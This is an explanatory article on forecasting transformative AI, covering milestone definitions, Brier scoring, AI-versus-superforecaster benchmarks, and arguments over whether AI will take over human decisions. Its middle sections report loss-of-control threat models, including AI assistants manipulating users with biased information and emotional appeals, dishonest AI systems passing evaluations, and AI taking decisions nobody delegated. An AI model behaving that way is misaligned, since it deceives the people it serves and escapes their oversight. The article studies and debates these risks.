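# AI and human judgement: whether machines will decide better than people, and what that means for forecasting transformative AI

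## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, and how likely it is to do so by a given year. Governments and companies use these estimates to plan, although forecasters have been wrong about AI before. Some researchers argue that AI systems will eventually make better judgements than people, and that people will then let AI make most of their decisions. When this might happen, and how far to trust a predicted date, depend on what counts as better judgement and which machine the forecaster has in mind.

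### Three senses of judgement

Judgement here means reaching a probability or a decision when there is no formula or complete data to settle the matter. For example, a mayor with a storm two days away has to estimate the chance that the river floods the town, decide how much disruption she will accept to keep people out of danger, and choose whether to evacuate. If *p* is the chance of a flood, *L* the harm it would do to an occupied town and *C* the harm done by evacuating, she should evacuate when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. At a 10% chance of flooding, she should evacuate only if she considers the flood more than ten times as bad as the evacuation. That comparison depends on what she values, so a weather model can't supply it.

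Anyone can score a mayor's flood probabilities against events, because the river either floods or does not, and a record builds up over many storms. Her choice whether to evacuate is harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she evacuates at a 10% chance of flooding, the evacuation will usually prove unnecessary, but she may still have been right to order it. People can score choices by their results where the goal is fixed and the situation repeats, as in chess or a randomised trial, but only relative to that goal.

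No outcome can show whether the ratio itself is correct. At most, one can check whether people apply such weights consistently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variation in human decisions, describes two judges in one courthouse who hand down different sentences for the same crime. People can fairly complain about the difference, but no later event will reveal which sentence was correct. Evidence that an AI forecasts better than people therefore bears on choices to the extent that they depend on probabilities, and it provides very little information about values.

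### The milestones

Forecasters predict dates for milestones, four of which recur. The broadest is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effect, a system can meet it while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky's longer version lists several ways to qualify. One is to do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a change. Another is to perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages. AI-based surveillance or weapons would also count if they were the main cause of the change.

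He conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and rates them all somewhat ambiguous.

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An older and much weaker definition of HLMI requires only that a system match an ordinary person's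 performance in most professions. The two definitions are easy to mix up, and at one point *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attaches the older wording to results that Grace and colleagues obtained with the stronger one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. A precise one comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks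 in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and it may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote to the same post words the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a harder target than AGI because it includes physical work and must be cheaper than a person.

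The automated coder, the milestone used by the AI Futures Project (the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*), is narrower. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it arrives when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to test this, so observers would have to infer whether the milestone had been reached. In November 2026 the group shifted its main focus to a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

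Suppose a system finished in 2032 reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments so well that energy, materials and medicine advance as far in ten years as they otherwise would have in a hundred. It cannot argue a case in court, run a payroll or fit a boiler. Karnofsky sketches something close to this, and by his definition it is transformative AI. It is not HLMI, because a single task it cannot do rules it out, and it is not the panel's AGI, because lawyers and payroll clerks still outperform it. If HLMI follows in 2060, a forecaster who gave 2032 for transformative AI and another who gave 2060 for HLMI would both be exactly right. Averaging their dates would give 2046, when neither arrived.

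Dates can also differ because forecasters are predicting different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing took two to four decades to appear. If AI follows a similar pattern, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, although software can spread much faster than electric motors did.

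### Timelines as distributions

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. It is better stated as a probability for each year than as a single year. Adding up these probabilities over time gives a rising curve. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%.

Few people have such a curve in mind, so surveyors build one from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, and averaged the curves. They gave half the researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Someone with a settled curve would answer consistently either way. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away for the group given years and 17 years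 away for the group given probabilities. Such a large gap from a change of format suggests that many respondents were making up the curve on the spot.

A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the 10% point of his timeline for automated coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90% point at 2085. He has since moved the median earlier, but the shape is typical, with five years between the 10% point and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90% point. The second gap is longer because there is a limit to how soon progress can arrive, whereas an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades.

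Some medians are also conditional. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's experts have a median of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, but these dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. The overall chance of AGI is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 20% by 2039. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, which is halfway between the median and the upper quartile, or around 2057. This calculation is rough, because it treats the medians of two separate questions as one person's answers, but a reader who takes 2050 as the even-odds year is several years too early.

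The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If a government ordered a long pause that delayed the automated coder, the delay would not count against the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Scoring a forecaster begins with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated at 20% if about one in five of the events they gave that probability occurred. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

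The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A second forecaster who says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels, scores 0.09.

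Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 2% and the other at 20%, and it happens. The first scores (1 − 0.02)², or 0.96, and the second scores (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, so both do worse than if they had said 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.0004 and 0.04, a much smaller difference. A very confident forecast scores slightly better than a more cautious one when it is right, but much worse when it is wrong.

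Squaring the error also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the real chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the real chance is 20%, the second person is exactly right and the first is badly overconfident, but the first still gets the better score on a single question 80% of the time, whenever the event doesn't happen. Over fifty independent questions of the same kind, the overconfident forecaster comes out ahead only about 5% of the time. But questions about AI are seldom independent. Someone who underrates the pace of progress will miss many of them together, so fifty questions about one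 year's models may provide no more evidence than a few independent ones.

People cannot score a forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 ends, and even then they will have only one outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI, which makes their calibration hard to check. People can instead look at experts' records on shorter-term questions about AI or other subjects. Those records are evidence of skill, but the skill may not carry over to an event without precedent.

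### Measuring what a system can do

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The results depend on a very large set of adjustable values called weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure that gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples or earn a reward. Nobody can yet tell everything a trained system can do by inspecting its weights, so people find out by giving it tasks.

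The best-known summary of such tests is the time horizon, from the Berkeley research group METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software, and runs AI models on the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate changes with the time people need. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the "human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability". A twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for twelve hours, or that it can do half of any job that takes a person that long. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter.

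The figures for the strongest models are imprecise, because a test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AIs than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

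A more basic doubt is whether METR's benchmark tests judgement. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and cites METR's own admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for value judgements. METR has begun to address this. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff graded new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks meanwhile remained exponential, so a long time horizon in software is weak evidence of good judgement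 where no program can check the answer.

Forecasters usually relate future AI abilities to effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with ten times the computation, and better methods let it reach the same performance with a third of what it needed before, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Efficiency gains measure how much less computation a model needs to reach the same level of ability, so forecasters must choose a measure of ability before they can calculate effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge this, and add that it seems increasingly doubtful whether a single figure for training computation determines what a model can do.

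## The argument that AI will take over human decisions

A machine can be better than people at a task without gaining any control over them. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player but make no decisions outside the game. Anyone who argues that AI will take over human decisions therefore has to show that people will hand decisions to a more competent machine and then be unable to take them back.

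The idea that machines will take over from people is almost as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could become cleverer by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip people. Information Age quotes his conclusion: "At some stage, therefore, we should have to expect the machines to take control." In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

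### The argument from inferiority

A modern version appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), a wiki page whose main author, Katja Grace, also led the surveys of AI researchers about HLMI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
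2. People will therefore give AI most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, because their better decision-making will let them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts notes that AI could also be superior by being cheaper or faster. A system that chooses suppliers only as well as a purchasing manager, but at a hundredth of the cost, could still replace the manager. So evidence that AI only matches human accuracy would not refute the argument.

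Delegation and manipulation are separate ways AI could take over human decisions. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on how the two might combine. AI assistants could feed users biased information and play on their emotions, and users could trust them with more and more important tasks, until the assistants effectively controlled large companies. Unlike ordinary delegation, this route depends on AI being very persuasive.

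Losing control would matter less if the AI systems in charge shared people's goals. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher quoted on the page, explains why people might be unable to tell whether they do. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Dishonest candidates can do as well as honest ones in interviews and work trials, and the child has no adult ally to help. The analogy gives a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the future would be bad. Some candidates would be honest, and developers have an advantage over the child because they train the candidates themselves.

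The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people already own software far superior to them and haven't lost power to it. A satnav picks a better route than the driver would, but the driver still picks the destination. This is reassuring as long as people keep choosing the goals. A company that asks an AI system which markets to enter, whom to hire and how to measure success is delegating decisions about its goals as well as how to reach them.

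### How competition could transfer control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. It holds that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI did the work, that reason would weaken. The paper compares this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

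Proponents of this argument expect competition to drive the shift from human to AI decisions. Suppose two online retailers each sell £100 million of goods a year. Each earns £20 million on those sales before fixed costs of £16 million, leaving a profit of £4 million. One hands its pricing to an AI system that adjusts thousands of prices a day, while the other leaves pricing to a team of managers who meet weekly. If the first retailer takes 5% of the second's remaining sales each year, the second's profit falls to £3 million after one year and about £2 million after two, and it makes a loss in the fifth year.

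Its directors might adopt the same system and have a manager approve every price. At ten seconds each, 4,000 daily changes would take about eleven hours to approve, so the manager would soon approve prices in bulk without reading them. The directors may prefer human pricing and still give it up, because otherwise the company will close. They would then face the same choice about hiring, suppliers and investment.

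The larger AI's advantage, the stronger this pressure. If the first retailer took only 0.1% of the second's sales each year, the second could stay profitable for more than two centuries. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a larger advantage. Companies can copy an AI system as soon as they have the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and meet minimum wages and safety rules for human staff, but they face few equivalent costs for AI, so they could choose AI even if it isn't better at the work. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid.

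States face similar pressure from rivals that give AI more say in defence and economic planning. For individuals, avoiding AI may become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or their taxes.

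*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because people keep some leverage as long as essential work depends on them. If AI ran most of a country's economy but the power stations and the army still needed human staff, those staff could strike or refuse orders. The full loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore requires AI to replace people in almost every important role.

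### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they expect people and organisations to stay in control.

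Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. A very capable AI system would likewise need access to money, machines or institutions before it could control anything. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence assume that it would gain such power, and therefore try to make it share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing it from gaining that power.

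They rely on existing engineering methods for this. A company can give a program access only to what its task requires, audit it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. The struggling retailer could let an AI system change any price by up to 10% and alert a manager only when it wanted to go further. The manager would then have a few dozen cases a day and could give each one some thought. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring human approval for every action usually fails, because the person starts approving everything without thought or the company loses to a less careful competitor.

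Limits also cost money, so competition pushes companies to relax them. If a rival allows changes of 30% and earns more, the retailer has a reason to loosen its own rule. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies are constantly tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end. They expect the risks to hold companies back, because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors. That is plausible when the company pays for the errors, but less so when other people do. Their own example is social media, where companies profited from recommendation algorithms while the public bore much of the alleged harm.

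Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people. They argue that humans are distinctive in their use of tools, so AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. But a team can always copy the AI's answer, so it need never do worse than the AI alone. If the team only copies, the AI makes the decision even though a person is nominally in charge, as the argument from inferiority predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Whether it happens elsewhere depends on whether people improve on the AI's answer.

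Finally, they expect institutions to take decades to adopt AI, which would give governments time to respond. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for something very like AGI within a few decades, and objects to calling that "normal". On this interpretation, he and the people he criticises disagree more about who will control AI than about what it will be able to do.

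### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The argument starts from chess, where a computer wins by examining far more positions than a person can. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes limits on computation, as in chess, from limits on knowledge, as in medical research, and argues that most tasks are not like chess. Thinking faster helps little when the missing information doesn't exist yet. He and Kapoor believe that geopolitical forecasting has a high "irreducible error", the error due to chance that no forecaster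 can avoid, and that trained people are already close to it.

A forecaster who states the real chance of an event, *q*, given everything anyone could know beforehand, still has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). This irreducible error is the limit on how well anyone can forecast. For a candidate with a 60% chance of winning, the limit is 0.24. If trained teams average 0.25 on such elections, even a perfect AI forecaster could improve on them by only 0.01. But nobody can observe *q*. If a better reading of the same evidence would have put the chance at 90%, the limit was 0.09 and the teams were far from it. An AI system that beat the teams would show that they had not reached the limit, but they could also be short of it if no AI system beat them.

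There are independent reasons to think the limit is high. *Long range subjective probability* describes a common view among scholars that small errors compound until long-range prediction becomes very poor. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give a reason to doubt machines in particular. Algorithms predict better than people in many fields, but geopolitics offers little numerical data and few sets of clearly similar past cases. Language models can read news reports and speeches directly, so this handicaps them less than it did older statistical programs.

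Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that human evolution never selected for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to expect people to be near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had always meant trained teams with data and tools, not unaided biological ability. They believe such teams can extract almost all the available information with fairly simple computing. They added that the irreducible error can change, since better polling lowers it, and that advances in AI can improve the forecasts of both people and machines.

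A fair test would therefore have to fix the tools and the date. It could give an AI system and several trained teams the same few hundred geopolitical questions and the same deadline. The teams could use simple programs, such as one that averages their forecasts, but not an equally capable AI, and nobody could adjust the AI's answers. The forecasting prediction would fail if the AI's Brier score were clearly lower (better) and stayed lower after a formula corrected the teams' calibration. The correction is necessary because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for people's poor calibration. They also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, so the testers would have to set a margin in advance.

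Forecasting tournaments already run similar contests, but not all their questions bear on the prediction. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that one benchmark mixes questions about real-world events with questions about interest rates, stock prices and temperatures, where long data series give AI an advantage. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the distinction is sound, so AI beating people at forecasting temperatures would not count against a prediction about elections.

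An AI system would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion if it got people to act against their own interests more often than skilled human persuaders can. They discount tests in which people merely say whether they believe a claim. They also discount a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Donation experiments therefore don't settle the prediction as they worded it, and experiments that try to talk people into serious harm would be unethical.

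If the prediction failed, their argument that AI will be easy to control would be weaker, because they say control is much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. But this would not refute their whole position. In the guide, they describe its core as a view of how technology affects society, in which benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI and many limits on its power lie outside the system itself. They admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that there was mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, but they did not treat this as a reason to give up their view.

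### Better predictions and conflicting values

Suppose AI comes to forecast much better than people, and the mayor gets more accurate flood probabilities as a storm approaches. If she considers a flood 20 times as bad as an evacuation, she should evacuate at any chance above 5%. A shopkeeper who considers it only 5 times as bad would wait until the chance passed 20%, so at 10% they disagree. A better forecast of 2% or 60% would end the disagreement, because both would then favor the same choice, but they would still disagree if the best available forecast remained 10%.

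Better prediction therefore reduces the number of cases in which values determine the outcome, but some remain. In those cases, an AI system can't make a better decision in any sense both people would accept, so its superior competence is no reason to let it decide.

This limits the argument from inferiority less than it may seem to, because a delegator needs only a goal and a belief that AI will serve it better. The retailer's directors agree that they want profit, and their conflict is with outsiders, such as customers who pay more or job applicants whom the company rejects. Delegation then affects whose values count. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, companies used to reject qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, and a person had to bear each decision. An applicant whom one employer's recruiter undervalues can try another employer, but if 200 employers use the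 same screening system with the same settings, every application meets the same bias. Whoever chose the settings has made a value judgement for all 200, perhaps without noticing.

### Where the law requires a person

People don't automatically delegate decisions to AI once it is competent. Narayanan points out in his slides that radiology jobs are set to grow for decades, apparently not because of any known skill at which radiologists outperform AI. In the guide, he and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

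Buyers also have reason to distrust a system's test results. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the illness.

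It is easier for a law to require that a person approve a decision than to ensure that they use their own judgement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which an expert has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to absorb liability. If a system asks for approval too often, the expert may start granting it by habit. Kulveit and colleagues describe the political equivalent, in which elected politicians formally make the decisions but rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Liability could even start to favour AI. If a system's diagnoses became clearly more reliable than doctors', a court might ask why a doctor had overruled one.

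People may want a human in some roles for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Narayanan asks in a set of slides whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. A defendant may accept a verdict because a judge heard the case and had to give reasons, and might not accept one from a more accurate machine. If legitimacy depends on the procedure, voters could keep human judges and legislators however good AI becomes, although they would have to accept any extra errors those humans make.

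Law can also remove the competitive pressure by binding all competitors. If every retailer had to have a person set its prices, none would lose sales to a faster, automated rival. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, where companies cut corners on safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs. No such regulator exists between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a country that deploys AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself, and that nuclear power never produced an arms race as nuclear weapons did. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and Kulveit and colleagues consider military competition one of the strongest reasons for states to give AI more authority. The argument that competitive pressure can be restrained is therefore weakest for armed forces, where a wrong decision could be hardest to undo.

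### Taking decisions back

People who delegate a decision still control it if they can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover doesn't qualify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, can't fly the plane, but they choose where to go and can refuse to use an airline that crashes.

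By this standard, AI Impacts' argument needs a further premise to get from "AI systems make most decisions" to "people lose control of the future", namely that people can't reverse the arrangement. In stock markets, people have at least been able to restrain automated decisions. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, and new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. The crash was sudden and obvious, and the curbs applied to every trader, so obeying them put nobody at a disadvantage.

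Slow harm is harder to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators have been slow to act on social media recommendation algorithms, partly because researchers still can't agree on how much of the harm the algorithms cause. People can also lose the ability to take over again. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation wears down human skill, which makes further delegation look more sensible, until nobody can effectively challenge the system. The retailer's directors could legally switch off their pricing system at any time. But after ten years they might have no staff who knew how to set prices, and their rival would still have its AI.

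People can check for this before it becomes permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Those figures would measure how much people have delegated, but not whether they could still do the work. To test that, the retailer could switch off its pricing system for one week a year and have its staff set the prices.

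## AI against the best human forecasters

The argument from inferiority starts from the premise that AI systems will make much better decisions than people. Forecasting real events is the cleanest way to test the part of that premise that can be scored. A language model may do well on an old exam because its training data included the answers, but that data can't include the result of next month's election. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, listed this among the advantages of its own test of AI forecasters, and added that such a test need never become too easy because people can keep writing harder questions.

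Testing a system on live questions means waiting for the answers. Researchers can avoid the wait with a backtest, in which they ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends and let it search only for pages published before those events. But even one page that was updated later can reveal the answer, so live questions are safer. A system can still copy other forecasters' predictions on live questions, which makes some of the best-known results harder to interpret.

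### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a program called a scaffold that runs them through a long research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines the steps in one of the strongest systems, which belongs to Cassi AI.

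To forecast whether dockworkers at a large port will strike before 1 March, Cassi's system would split the question into smaller ones, such as when the current contract expires and how often the union has gone on strike before, and write search queries for each. It would collect recent reports and discard any that were out of date or irrelevant. Several language models would then make forecasts from the remaining reports, and another model would analyse their reasoning and produce a final probability. This last step can do more than average the numbers. If three models forecast 12%, 15% and 40%, the median is 15%. But if only the third forecast took into account that talks broke down yesterday, the best answer is probably closer to 40%.

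Metaculus runs much simpler bots to compare language models. Each one searches the internet, follows a prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times and combines the answers. The prompt tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way each outcome could come about. It also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

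In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in Metaculus's bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best came 18th out of 173, behind bots that mostly had more elaborate scaffolds. Between those two tournaments, a Metaculus survey of developers found that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

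In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) argues that the main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. He works with Preseen, a company that builds them, and estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville used to think that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back. He now believes that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis instead. He notes that the systems still can't open some web pages, and that they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections that a person would make.

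AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster than human ones. The Economist, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times (2026), reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within five minutes it had read at least 16 websites and put the chance at 7%, though nobody can score that forecast for years.

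### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which it describes as the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets such as Polymarket and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On platforms without trading, the users' combined forecast serves as the probability.

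The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* (2026) that a database can settle two of the institute's own examples of market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. But a database can also settle who won an election, so the relevant difference is how well past figures predict the answer. By that standard, only the temperature question closely resembles a dataset question.

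The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and a system could get a low (good) Brier score just because its questions were easy, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the institute takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market price's score on the same questions. If an AI system scores 0.12 where the price scores 0.15, its adjusted score is −0.03. A person who scores 0.08 where the price scores 0.07 gets +0.01. The AI's adjusted score is better even though its raw score is worse.

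By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On these, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its own set of later questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well models answered them. The overall ranking weights the two types equally.

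In July 2026 the institute reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median. The institute said the evidence was more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

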